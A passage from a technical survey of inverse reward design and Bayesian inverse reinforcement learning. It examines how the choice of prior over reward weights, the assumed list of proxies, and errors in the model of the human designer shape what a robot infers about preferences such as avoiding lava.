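Only the first factor depends on which proxy the designer wrote. Two engineers with different lists of proxies can therefore reach the same posterior, for any proxy on both lists, if their priors differ by the ratio of their values of Z̃(w). In the table, an engineer who assumes m = 0.95 would need prior odds for d = 5 over d = 0 about 17 times higher than those of a colleague who assumes m = 0.05 to reach the same posterior. Nobody could tell from the posterior alone whether an engineer had an unusual prior or an unusual list. The agreement lasts for only one proxy, because the prior enters the calculation once and Z̃(w) enters again with every further proxy.

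### Two approximations to Z̃

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Z̃(w) as an integral over proxy weights. If those weights could take any real value, the integral would be infinite, because in a finite yard each proxy adds at least some fixed positive amount. So the engineer has to limit the range of proxies or make some more likely than others. Even then, the integral is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every proxy, so the 2017 paper uses two approximations instead.

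The first draws a finite set of proxies at random, works out the behaviour each one produces, and adds up their exponentials. The distribution used for the draws then determines m. Rare behaviours can be missed by chance. For example, a behaviour that 1% of proxies produce is absent from 37% of samples of 100. If the missing behaviour would be by far the best under a candidate w, the sum comes out much too small and w looks more plausible than it should. The researchers found that it helped to add the behaviour that w itself would produce, probably because this reduces the problem.

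Adding the candidate true reward to the sampled proxies assumes that the designer could always have written down her true reward, and it changes the evidence. Suppose one of 20 sampled proxies produces A. For any candidate that prefers A, the added entry also produces A, so two of the 21 entries do, and the limit on the evidence falls from 20:1 to 10.5:1.

Equation 3 in the paper, the formula for this sum, appears to contain an error. Each sampled proxy contributes exp(β w·φᵢ), but the candidate's behaviour, φ_w, contributes only w·φ_w, with no β and no exponential. As printed, the formula contradicts the paper's proof that a constant shift in the features leaves the posterior unchanged, because the shift multiplies the exponential terms but adds a number to the plain one. The plain term can also be negative enough to make the "probability" negative. Replacing it with exp(β w·φ_w) removes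 both problems, so this is very likely what the researchers meant. It is unclear from the paper whether their code had the same omission.

Their second approximation is the trajectory-based one from the last section:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

Each trajectory counts once, no matter how many proxies would lead to it, even if none would. The designer is in effect choosing a trajectory, so the language she writes rewards in no longer matters.

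β also changes its meaning. It is now a power outside the integral, and the likelihood becomes [exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β. Doubling β and halving w no longer cancel. The slope of the log-likelihood is β times the difference between φ̃ and the average feature counts of an agent that plans with w. The difference is zero when w equals the proxy weights, because φ̃ came from an agent that planned with them. So in the informed directions, this likelihood peaks at the proxy exactly as written, and a larger β only makes the peak sharper.

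In the two-route yard, where Alice's proxy makes the detour worth 1.2 more than the short cut, the agent takes the detour 77% of the time. With β = 10, the trajectory approximation makes a true advantage of 1.2 about 500 times as likely as one of 5. Under the exact formula, the two advantages would be almost equally likely if her only alternative was the same proxy with its signs reversed, since either would lead her to write what she did. Raising β to express confidence in Alice's competence therefore also favours a literal reading of her numbers under the approximation, much as a prior centred on the proxy does.

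The Lavaland experiment was a poor test of the difference between the two approximations, because neither affects the lava weight in the simple worlds.

### When the list is wrong

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is mistaken about a person's options. In their example, a shopper buys the expensive peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. They name proxy rewards as another case in which the robot has to guess the options, but their experiments used demonstrations. They ran these experiments in four small grid worlds, with a uniform prior and a robot that planned with the posterior mean reward.

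Freedman and colleagues randomly generated the person's real options and the options the robot assumed, with 24 trials for each way the two lists could differ. When the best demonstration was on both lists, a robot whose list was too short tended to be overconfident, and one whose list was too long was underconfident by the same amount. The effects on performance were small and cancelled out. They prove that these effects must cancel if the person would choose the same thing from either list and the two lists are just as likely to be the other way round.

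Problems arose when the robot's list contained the best option and the person's did not. The mean loss in true reward was 0.23 if the robot's list also included all of the person's actual options, and 2.06 if it left some of them out. The median loss was zero in both cases and the worst single loss was 24.7, so the means mostly reflect a few very large losses. In the worst cases, the person chose the best of her bad options, which happened to be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot inferred roughly the opposite of what she wanted. Similarly, if Alice never thinks of a proxy that would lead the robot along a clean path, but the robot assumes that she did, it will conclude that she prefers a muddy path.

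Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large list. For IRD, an engineer also has to consider how the list is spread over behaviours, because many proxies can produce the same behaviour. If one of twenty proxies produces A, adding 360 more that all produce A raises m from 0.05 to 0.95, and the evidence for a strong preference over indifference can then no longer exceed 1.05 to 1.

Mindermann and colleagues used short lists of proxies, which avoid most of this guesswork because Z̃(w) is then a sum over known alternatives. If K options lead to K different behaviours, m is 1/K, and one answer can raise the odds of a strong preference over indifference by at most a factor of K. The agent still has to assume that the designer looked at every option, and Mindermann and colleagues assumed in their simulations that longer lists would not make her answers worse.

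### A wrong model of the designer and a wrong prior

The two hypotheses from the first section can be used to compare a bad prior with a wrong model of Alice's mistakes. The detour is worth either one unit more to her than the short cut or one unit less, and β is 1. Each detour proxy multiplies the odds that she prefers the detour by e, about 2.7, and each short-cut proxy divides them by e. Suppose she prefers the detour, but the prior gave this a probability of only 1%. If she makes mistakes at the rate the model assumes, about ten independent proxies will on average bring the odds to even. Now suppose the prior is 50% and she still prefers the detour, but she misjudges distances and writes the short-cut proxy 60% of the time. After 50 proxies, the odds will typically be about 22,000 to 1 that she prefers the short cut, and more proxies will make the agent even more confident of this. Hadfield-Menell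 and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent mistakes, and they leave systematic biases to future work.

A wrong prior does more harm when there is only one proxy, as is usual in IRD. The proxy can change the odds by a factor of 2.7 at most, which is too little to overcome the 99 to 1 odds against a hypothesis with a 1% prior.

Researchers have studied wrong models of people mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, and they disagree about how serious the problem is. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that in any problem with continuous actions, given any data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate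 rewards. Their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in a very narrow window around the actions in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a natural bias that works this way.

The second result is more hopeful. The expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the gap between the true and assumed behaviour, where c is a lower limit on the curvature of the log-likelihood. In experiments with simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, the error in the reward shrank as the assumed model approached the real behaviour. The same happened in a test based on ten people, many of whom crashed the lander because they misjudged gravity. But each task had only one unknown number, and the proof assumes that a single reward fits the data best. In IRD the curvature is zero in every uninformed direction, so c is zero and the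 bound is infinite.

Skalse and Abate object to assuming a unique best reward and to measuring errors by the distance between reward parameters. A tiny reward for crossing grass and a tiny penalty for it are close together as numbers, but they rank every pair of routes in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when the rankings are reversed. If the set of candidate rewards is rich enough, no continuous model of behaviour is safe by this measure against even the smallest error in the observed policy, because someone who very slightly likes crossing grass behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly dislikes it. They also show that any error in the assumed discount rate (how fast the person's concern for later rewards falls off), or in how actions lead from one state to the next, can result in a distance of at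 least about 0.5.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, bound the effect of a wrong discount rate by a multiple of the error. The two results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions, while Hong and colleagues exclude the ambiguous cases by assumption. Skalse and Abate's pessimistic result seems closer to IRD, where ambiguity is normal, but it shows only that bad cases exist, not how common they are. The prior can help here. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate rewards to exclude the troublesome pairs, but warn that the true reward must remain among the candidates.

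A prior that excludes the true reward behaves like a wrong model. Mindermann and colleagues tested this case with an agent that considered only linear rewards, although the true reward included interactions between features. The agent became confident but still performed badly in new environments.

More recent work mostly tries to tolerate an imperfect model of people or to assume less about them. Villin and colleagues allow for a demonstrator who acts on a slightly wrong reward, or with a different β from the assumed one. Part of the resulting loss shrinks with more demonstrations, but another part, proportional to the demonstrator's own shortfall, does not. For an error in β, their limit on the shortfall grows with the square of the relative error, so it is 25 times as large for a 50% error as for a 10% one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption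 that the person's policy stays fixed and infers rewards from someone who is still learning. *Supervised Reward Inference* learns the link between reward and behaviour from a dataset of demonstrations. Doing the same for IRD would require a collection of proxies whose designers' true rewards were known, which would be difficult to obtain. None of these studies varies the prior alongside the model of the person.

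For lava, a wrong model is most dangerous when it makes the agent see evidence that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent is wrong about the training environment and believes that Alice's proxy sent the robot over three cells of lava, while her only alternative would have sent it along an otherwise identical route without lava. If β = 0.5 and the prior spreads lava weights evenly between −9 and 9, the agent's probability that Alice likes lava rises from 50% to 95%.

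## Uniform priors and what they assume

Researchers who need a prior over rewards often choose a uniform one, which makes every candidate within some range equally plausible. Mindermann and colleagues did so, as did Freedman and colleagues. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a uniform prior and leave the effects of other priors to future work. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use one too and mention that a different prior could include knowledge about the task or the demonstrator. An engineer who wants a uniform prior must first choose a range, a shape, the units of each feature and the list of features. Each of these choices affects what the agent concludes, even though uniform priors are attractive because they seem to assume nothing.

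### No limits at all

The simplest uniform prior sets no limits on the weights and treats every list of weights, however large, as equally plausible. It is unusable for lava, as Poirier's warning about improper priors implied. It usually fails for dirt and grass too, even though the proxy provides evidence about them.

Suppose Alice could have written any of n proxies, and that under some weights w, her proxy j produces the best training behaviour on the list. The likelihood is one divided by a sum of n terms, exp(β w·(φᵢ − φⱼ)). No other proxy does better under w, so every exponent is zero or negative, every term is at most 1, and the likelihood is at least 1/n. As w is scaled up, the terms for worse behaviours shrink towards zero and the likelihood rises towards 1/k, where k is the number of proxies, including hers, that produce the same behaviour. The weights that favour her behaviour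 fill an infinite cone, and the likelihood is at least 1/n throughout it, so the integral of the likelihood is infinite and it cannot be normalised into a probability distribution.

In the last section, widening a uniform prior made the agent surer of what the designer preferred. It also makes the agent expect a stronger preference. In the two-route yard with β = 1, suppose Alice chooses between one detour proxy and one short-cut proxy, and the prior on the detour's advantage is uniform between −D and D. After she writes the detour proxy, the detour's expected advantage is 4.8 if D is 10 and 500 if D is 1,000. It grows without limit as D does.

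However, the integral can be finite if the proxy is weak. Such a proxy might make the robot take the detour 77% of the time, while other proxies on the list make it do so 95% or 10% of the time. Whichever route Alice prefers, some other proxy would then have served her better, and the stronger her preference, the less likely she is to have written this one, so the likelihood falls to zero in both directions. The same is true of the trajectory approximation from the last section, whose likelihood peaks at the proxy as written. But an engineer can't rely on this, and it never helps with uninformed directions.

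*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) similarly rejects the constant prior for demonstrations because the set of rewards that explain an expert's behaviour is unbounded.

### Cubes, spheres and diamonds

An engineer therefore has to limit the weights, and how she does so determines the shape of the set of allowed weights. Mindermann and colleagues limited each weight separately, to between −9 and 9, which gives a square with two features, a cube with three, and a higher-dimensional cube with more. The engineer could instead limit the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), which gives a disc with two features, a ball with three, and a higher-dimensional ball with more. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, which gives the outline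 of a diamond with two features.

They impose a limit because multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the best plan unchanged but multiplies the reward lost to a bad plan by the same number. Without a fixed scale, that loss could be any size. The best plan depends only on the direction of the weights, meaning their signs and their proportions to one another, so the shapes can be compared by how they treat different directions. A prior uniform over a ball treats all directions alike.

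A uniform prior over a cube favours directions towards the corners over directions along the axes. The probability it gives a direction is proportional to the volume of a very narrow cone from the centre to the cube's surface, which grows with the nth power of the cone's length, where n is the number of features. If the weights run from −1 to 1, a cone along an axis has length 1 and a cone towards a corner has length √n. The corner direction is therefore favoured by a factor of (√n)ⁿ, or n to the power n/2, which is 2 for two features, 16 for four and 100,000 for ten. In the diamond, a cone towards one of the cube's corners has length 1/√n, so the factor is the same but favours the axes.

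An axis direction represents a designer who cares about only one feature, and a corner direction represents one who cares equally about all of them. With three features, the probability that a single feature matters more to the designer than all the others combined is 50% under the cube, 65% under the sphere and 75% under the diamond. With ten features, it is about 2% under the diamond and 1 in 362,880 under the cube. An engineer who believes that Alice mainly wants the robot to reach the target, and cares little about everything else, should not use a cube over ten weights, but might well do so because it looks neutral.

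The factor becomes very large in problems of realistic size. It is about 10¹³ for the flight-shopping task, which had 20 features, and about 10⁴⁰ for the grid worlds that Brown and colleagues ran, which had 48. They drew the simulated true weights at random and scaled them so that their absolute values summed to 1, and Brown and Niekum normalise the candidates in the same way. The method did well in these tests, but a simulated designer whose weights are drawn this way is unlikely to expose a badly shaped prior.

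The shape also affects whether the agent's beliefs about one weight depend on another. The weights are independent in a cube, but on a sphere or a diamond they share a fixed total, so evidence that grass matters a lot limits how much lava can matter.

### Units and duplicate features

Suppose each cell of the yard is two metres wide. One engineer counts both grass and dirt in cells and gives each weight a uniform prior between −1 and 1. Under this prior, there is a 50% probability that a cell of grass matters more to Alice than a cell of dirt. A colleague uses the same prior but counts grass in cells and dirt in metres. A cell of dirt now adds 2 to the dirt feature, so its worth ranges from −2 to 2, and the probability that a cell of grass matters more drops to 25%. The choice of units therefore changes what a uniform prior assumes about Alice, even though neither engineer intended it to.

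The choice of which weight to fix as the reference can matter even more. In the flight example, the price weight was fixed at −1 per dollar, and the unknown was how many dollars a stop costs Alice. If that cost has a uniform prior between one and nine dollars, the probability that it exceeds five dollars is 50%. But the engineer could equally have fixed the weight on a stop at −1 and treated the price weight as unknown. The same range of trade-offs then corresponds to price weights between −1 and −1/9, and a uniform prior over those weights gives only a 10% probability that a stop costs Alice more than five dollars.

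Listing a feature twice also changes the prior. Suppose a robot has two grass sensors that always agree, and each has a weight with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The value of a grass cell depends on the sum of the two weights, which ranges from −2 to 2 and is most likely to be near zero. The probability that grass matters more than dirt, which has only one sensor, rises from 50% to 58%. With ten grass sensors it would be about 79%. Exact copies are rare, but features that measure nearly the same thing have nearly the same effect. These are common, especially when a neural network supplies the features. An engineer who adds five slightly different measures of comfort and one of safety has made the prior assume that comfort probably matters more than safety.

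One remedy is to divide each feature by how much it varies between the possible training behaviours, which makes the units irrelevant. But lava, the feature whose inferred weight depends most on the prior, doesn't vary at all in training, so the engineer would be dividing by zero.

### Jeffreys priors and maximum entropy

Statisticians have more principled answers to the problem of units. The best known comes from Harold Jeffreys, who proposed a prior proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to small changes in the unknowns. When the units change, the prior changes to match, so engineers who follow the rule reach the same conclusions whatever units they choose.

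For IRD, the Fisher information is the curvature of the log-likelihood from the section on uninformed directions. In the two-proxy yard, where p is the probability that Alice writes the detour proxy, the Jeffreys prior makes the density of p proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This density has a finite integral, so it needs no limits. After Alice writes the detour proxy, the posterior probability that she prefers the detour is 82% for every β and every choice of units, whereas under a flat prior it depends on D.

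The drawback of the Jeffreys prior is that it depends on the experiment. With β = 1, it places half its probability on advantages of less than about 1.8 units in either direction, and with β = 10 on advantages of less than 0.18. If every distance in the yard doubled, typical weights per cell would halve, though nothing about Alice had changed. It is odd for a prior belief about a person's wishes to depend on the map she was given. The Jeffreys prior also doesn't exist when lava is among the features, because the Fisher information is zero in an uninformed direction, which makes the determinant zero for every list of weights. An engineer could apply the rule to the informed part alone, where it would also handle duplicated sensors, but she would still need another prior for lava.

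A different rule, maximum entropy, has the engineer write down what she knows as constraints and choose the most spread-out distribution that satisfies them, as measured by entropy. If she knows only that a weight lies between two limits, the rule gives a uniform distribution. If she knows only its mean and variance, it gives a Gaussian. If she knows only that it is positive and has a certain mean, it gives an exponential. The uniform and exponential priors in the earlier flight example are both maximum-entropy priors, yet they led to different purchases.

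The rule turns constraints into a prior but doesn't supply the constraints. For continuous quantities, it also requires choosing a scale on which to measure how spread out the prior is. An engineer who works in dollars per stop and one who works in stops per dollar would each get a prior that is uniform in their own units over the same range of trade-offs, and they would still disagree about five-dollar stops.

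### Three routes

The shape of a uniform prior can change how likely each of a robot's options is to be the best one. In a small example, the features are flowers and water, with weights w₁ and w₂, and the robot has three routes. One passes a flower bed, with feature counts (1, 0), one passes a pond, with counts (0, 1), and one passes both at a distance, with counts (0.6, 0.6). The third route earns 0.6(w₁ + w₂), which is more than either alternative earns only if both weights are positive and neither is more than 1.5 times the other.

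The probability that each route is best under four uniform priors is as follows:

| Uniform prior over | Compromise is best | Flower route is best | Pond route is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| the diamond | 5.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| the circle of directions | 6.3% | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| the square from −1 to 1 | 8.3% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| the square from 0 to 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On the circle, the directions that favour the compromise run from 33.7° to 56.3°, which is 22.6° out of 360°. In the square from 0 to 1, one triangle favours the flower bed and another favours the pond, each with an area of one third. The strip between them covers the remaining third and favours the compromise.

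Most of the difference comes from the signs of the weights. The first three priors allow for the possibility that Alice dislikes flowers or water, in which case she would not choose a route that passes both. The square from 0 to 1 excludes that possibility, and it is the only one of the four priors that makes the three routes equally likely to be best. Its neutrality about the routes therefore comes from the strong assumption that Alice likes both features.

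Evidence does not always narrow the gap. Suppose the training map had only the flower bed and the pond, and Alice, who is perfectly rational, wrote a proxy that chose the flower bed. The agent learns that w₁ exceeds w₂. The four shapes are symmetric between the two weights, so the probability that the compromise is best stays the same as in the table.

The equal split also depends on the routes. If the third route came a little closer to both attractions and counted 0.7 of each, it would be the best route with probability 57% under a uniform prior on the square from 0 to 1.

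### A prior that treats policies equally

Lazzati and Metelli set out to build a uniform prior that is neutral about behaviour. They study an agent that watches an expert in one environment and must then act in another. Each action in each state has its own reward, with no shared features. They prefer to average over the candidate rewards rather than guard against the worst of them, so they need a prior. The usual choice gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, and they trace it to Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

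They prove that this cube gives some policies more volume than others. Their example can be told as a story about two rooms. In the first, the expert can stay or walk to the second. In the second, she can do A or B, but she can't leave. That makes four policies and four unknown rewards. Suppose she cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present, so that the one-off reward for walking hardly counts. The policy "stay in the first room, and do A if ever in the second" is optimal if staying is worth at least as much as A, and A at least as much as B. Three independent draws from the same range fall into a given order one time in six, so this policy gets a volume of 8/3 out of the cube's 16. An equal share would be 4. The other policy that stays also gets a sixth of the volume, and the two that leave get a third each.

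If rewards depend only on the state, a uniform prior over rewards can give some policies no chance of being optimal. For example, an expert might be able to stay or switch in either of two states. Always switching is then optimal only if the two states have exactly the same reward, which has probability zero under the uniform prior.

A uniform prior over the cube also gives some noisy experts more weight than others. With one state, two actions and a standard noise level, the difference between the two rewards equals the log-odds that the expert picks the first action. Lazzati and Metelli compare an expert who picks the actions equally often with one who splits them one third to two thirds. The rewards that explain the first expert form a segment of length 2 inside the square, while those that explain the second form a segment of length 1.31. Under their formula, the length falls to zero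 once the difference reaches 2, so this prior rules out any expert who picks one action more than 88% of the time.

A uniform prior over the cube gives equal probability to every policy an optimal expert could follow, when averaged over environments with random transition probabilities. This is because for every environment there is another in which two policies have swapped places. The result does not hold for noisy experts, and an agent has to act on evidence from one particular environment, not an average over many.

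Whether the unequal shares are a fault depends on what the engineer is ignorant of. Lazzati and Metelli argue that the shares assume knowledge nobody has. But they are reasonable in the example, because the second room offers two activities and the first only one, so someone with random tastes will find her favourite in the second room two times in three. An engineer who knows nothing about the expert's tastes should therefore expect the expert to leave. The engineer can be neutral about tastes or about behaviour, but generally not about both.

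### How the replacement works

Lazzati and Metelli replace the cube with a set defined by two quantities. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from state s onwards, where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The advantage A(s, a) is how much the expert would lose by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Any reward for which a policy π is optimal has the form

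r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state) + A(s, a)

with A equal to zero for the actions that π takes. The new set limits the value and advantage functions instead of the rewards: V must lie between −C₁k and C₁k, and A between −C₂ and 0. C₁ and C₂ are constants the engineer chooses, and k is a correction that depends on the policy.

With S states and N actions in each, the allowed combinations of V and A for one policy fill a box with volume

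(2C₁k)ˢ × C₂ to the power S(N − 1)

where the first exponent is also S. Turning these combinations into rewards stretches or shrinks the volume by the determinant of a matrix that describes how π moves between states. Lazzati and Metelli define k so that kˢ is one over that determinant, and the two cancel. What remains is the same for every deterministic policy, so in the two-room example each of the four gets a quarter. They prove matching results for two models of noisy experts, provided that every action has at least some minimum probability and C₂ is large enough.

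They describe the new set as close in size to the original cube. They prove that, for suitable constants, it contains the original cube and fits inside a larger one. But the larger cube runs from −380 to 361 with γ = 0.9 and the smallest constants they allow for an optimal expert, so this guarantee is loose.

Suppose the agent sees the expert stay in the first room. Under the original cube, it can conclude that staying is worth more to her than either A or B. Under the replacement, the values of the two rooms remain independent, and each is equally likely to be higher. The set includes rewards that make the walk between the rooms extremely unpleasant, and these explain her staying just as well. So the agent learns nothing about which room she would rather be in. This is a serious drawback of neutrality about policies, and many people would find the cube's conclusion more natural.

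### The average reward

The new set is symmetric, so its average is easy to compute. V is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. A averages to −C₂/2 for every action the expert rejects. After shifting and rescaling, the average reward for an optimal expert is 1 for the action she takes in a state she visits, 0 for any other action there, and 1/N for every action in a state she never visits. For a noisy expert who visits every state, it is the logarithm of the probability that she takes the action. Under the other noise model, it is the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability of her most likely action.

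Averaging usually requires sampling thousands of rewards, so a formula is convenient. It also shows that the prior leads to repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if an optimal expert visits every state, and there are no new constraints, her old policy is optimal under the average reward in any new environment. In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, they reverse the arrow keys in the new environment, so that "left" moves the agent right. Planning with the average reward still tends to replay the expert's key presses. If she pressed "right" to reach the right-hand side, the same key presses now move the agent the wrong way. They compare the resulting behaviour with a policy that mimics the expert, but don't measure how much true reward it earns.

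Unvisited states show the prior at its purest. In a grid with five actions, each action in such a state is worth 0.2, more than an unfamiliar action in a familiar state and less than a repeat of what the expert did. The agent has no evidence about these states. In an appendix, Lazzati and Metelli let the prior weight some policies more heavily than others. Following their derivation through, the average reward of an action in an unvisited state is then the probability, among policies that fit the demonstration, that the expert would have taken that action there. (The formula they print gives the probability that she would not have, which disagrees with their own 1/N when all policies have equal weight.)

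### A new environment

The volumes are equal only in the environment for which the engineer built the set. Lazzati and Metelli show this with another pair of states. In the old environment, the expert chooses between two actions in the first state and stays there either way. In the new one, the second action leads to the second state. With C₁ = 1, C₂ = 2 and γ close to 1, their volumes imply that staying is optimal with probability one third and moving with probability two thirds. A larger C₂ makes the split more uneven.

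This is an awkward result for a method meant to carry behaviour over to new environments. Although the prior is neutral about which policy the agent will see, it makes some policies more likely than others to turn out to be right. Lazzati and Metelli anticipate this objection and say they don't claim the expert's reward came from this distribution. They use it as a mathematical device that is less optimistic than picking any reward that fits and less cautious than planning for the worst. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it means giving up the claim that the algorithm's output is what a rational agent should believe.

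### From demonstrations to proxies

Their data are demonstrations, but the objection to the cube applies to proxies too, since IRD reduces each proxy to the behaviour it produces in training. A uniform prior over weights makes some of those behaviours more likely than others to be the best, whether the agent observes them directly or works them out from a proxy. An engineer can measure this by drawing weights from her prior, computing the best plan on the training map for each draw, and counting how often each plan comes up. If one plan comes up 90% of the time, her prior gave that plan a 90% chance of being the best before Alice wrote anything, and she should check whether she believed that.

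The choice of shape also affects the list of possible proxies. Suppose the three routes were the training map. If the possible proxies were spread evenly over the circle, 6.3% of them would lead to the compromise route. By the 1/m rule from the last section, such a proxy could then be up to 16 times as likely under a strong preference for the compromise as under indifference. If the proxies were spread evenly over the square from 0 to 1, the limit would be 3 times.

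The remedy is harder to apply to IRD. Lazzati and Metelli's construction works because every action in every state has its own reward, so for any given policy, some reward makes it the only optimal one. IRD usually describes rewards with a few shared features, and then some behaviours are never uniquely best. If the third route had counts of (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two, no weights would put it strictly ahead of both, and no prior over the weights could give it a share of a third.

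Where every behaviour is best for some weights, an engineer could reweight the prior until each behaviour had an equal share of the prior probability. With the circle and counts of (0.6, 0.6), she would have to make each direction that favours the compromise about seven times as plausible as each of the others. With counts of (0.7, 0.7), she would have to make it less than four times as plausible. Her beliefs about how much Alice likes flowers would then depend on where the path is, as they do with the Jeffreys prior.

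Treating training behaviours equally can't determine the prior on the lava weight, because that weight has no effect on them. The uniform priors over the cube, the sphere and the diamond are all symmetric about zero, so they make Alice as likely to want lava as to want to avoid it, which few people who know what lava is would believe.

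## Gaussian, sparse and proxy-centred priors

The proxy gives no information about whether Alice would mind lava, so an engineer with an opinion on this must put it into the prior. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) suggest uniform, Gaussian, Laplace and Beta priors. They place them on the reward of each state, but the same formulas work for feature weights. A prior concentrated near zero then expresses the belief that most features hardly matter to Alice, rather than that most states are neutral.

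### Four shapes for a single weight

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the uniform prior to someone who is completely agnostic. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they recommend one of these:

Gaussian: P(w) = exp(−w²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Laplace: P(w) = exp(−|w|/b) / 2b

Here σ and b determine how large a typical weight is. The Gaussian suits an engineer who expects many features to matter moderately and none to matter enormously, while the Laplace suits one who expects many small weights and an occasional large one. If she can't rule out a weight far larger than the others, she could use a Cauchy prior, which isn't on their list. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 + w²/c²), where c is its scale.

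To compare them, choose the scales so that each prior puts half its probability between −1 and 1:

| Prior | Probability of a weight within 0.1 of zero | Probability of a weight below −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −2 to 2 | 5.0% | none |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.48 | 5.4% | 1 in 130 billion |
| Laplace, b = 1.44 | 6.7% | 1 in 2,048 |
| Cauchy, c = 1 | 6.3% | 1 in 32 |

The four priors are almost the same near zero, and their large differences are in the tails. Only the Cauchy gives much probability to a lava weight as low as Alice's −10.

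None of these priors gives any probability to a weight of exactly zero. An engineer who believes that nine features in ten are irrelevant can use a spike-and-slab prior, which sets each weight to zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws it from a Gaussian. This expresses her belief directly, but the agent must consider every combination of relevant and irrelevant features. The flight-shopping task has 20 features, which give over a million combinations.

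Ramachandran and Amir's fourth shape is for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low or negative ones. With M as the highest possible reward, it is

Beta: P(w) = 1 / (π√(w(M − w))), for w between 0 and M

Their printed Beta and Laplace formulas do not integrate to one, but this is harmless because their sampler only compares densities. The Beta formula doesn't match the description very well. It is symmetric, with 20% of its probability in each of the top and bottom tenths of the range, so it makes goals as common as ordinary states. It also excludes negative rewards. An asymmetric Beta distribution, stretched to cover negative values, would be closer to the description.

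### Does the right shape help?

One of the few experiments to vary the prior is in Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They drew true weights from a Gaussian, generated ten demonstrations of 50 steps in a grid world, and inferred the weights twice, once with a uniform prior and once with the Gaussian that had produced them. They measured the distance from the inferred weights to the true ones, and the true reward that the agent lost by acting on what it had inferred. An agent that used the posterior mean reward did as follows, averaged over ten sets of demonstrations:

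| Number of weights | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, Gaussian | Lost reward, uniform | Lost reward, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.27 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| 64 | 3.78 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 144 | 5.67 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 7.89 | 1.71 | 2.24 | 0.90 |

The correct prior reduced the weight error every time, but in the two smaller problems the agent lost more reward with it. Choi and Kim also tested the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable reward. With the MAP estimate, the correct prior reduced the loss in five of the six problems.

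The drop in weight error may be less impressive than it looks. The paper gives the variance of the true weights as 0.1, which would give a vector of 1,024 weights a length of about 10. But the MAP errors on that problem are between 3.1 and 3.2, almost exactly the error from guessing zero for every weight if 0.1 is the standard deviation instead. The match is similar for 576 weights. The Gaussian prior may therefore have reduced the error mainly by keeping the estimates close to zero, in which case lost reward is the better measure.

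Using an algorithm with no explicit prior can still amount to choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, given an expert's complete and optimal policy, an algorithm Ng and Russell published in 2000 returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim show that several later methods correspond to MAP estimates under uniform or Gaussian priors.

### Rewards that resemble one another

A Gaussian prior over all the weights together has a mean for each weight, collected in a list μ, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each weight varies and how the weights move together:

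P(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ))

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) interpret μ as the engineer's belief and Σ as her confidence in it. They show that if the expert is perfect and the agent has seen the expert's choice in every state, finding the MAP estimate is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. The MAP estimate is then the reward closest to μ, with distance measured by Σ, that makes all the expert's choices optimal. But a reward of zero everywhere makes any choice optimal, so if μ is zero, the MAP estimate collapses towards no preferences. In that case, the engineer needs a more informative centre or a likelihood that favours stronger preferences.

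Qiao and Beling also use a Gaussian process, which does not assume that the reward is linear in the features. The process makes the rewards of any set of situations jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend on how similar their features are. A common choice is a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²) between two situations whose features are a distance d apart, where the engineer chooses the length ℓ. If lava is 1.18ℓ away from grass, their correlation is 0.5, as in the earlier example. If it is 3ℓ away, the correlation is about 0.01, and evidence about grass hardly affects the agent's beliefs about lava. This prior is reasonable if the features reflect the similarities Alice cares about. A feature for surface roughness might put lava close to gravel, while one for temperature would put it far from everything else in the yard.

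Similarity can also depend on which states are neighbours. Ramachandran and Amir tested this in simulated adventure games where an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. They treated two states as neighbours if they differed in one respect, such as whether a door was locked, and linked neighbours' rewards with a prior based on the Ising model from the physics of magnets. This prior gave clearly smaller reward errors than uniform or Gaussian priors. The result is encouraging, though they had designed the prior for games of this kind.

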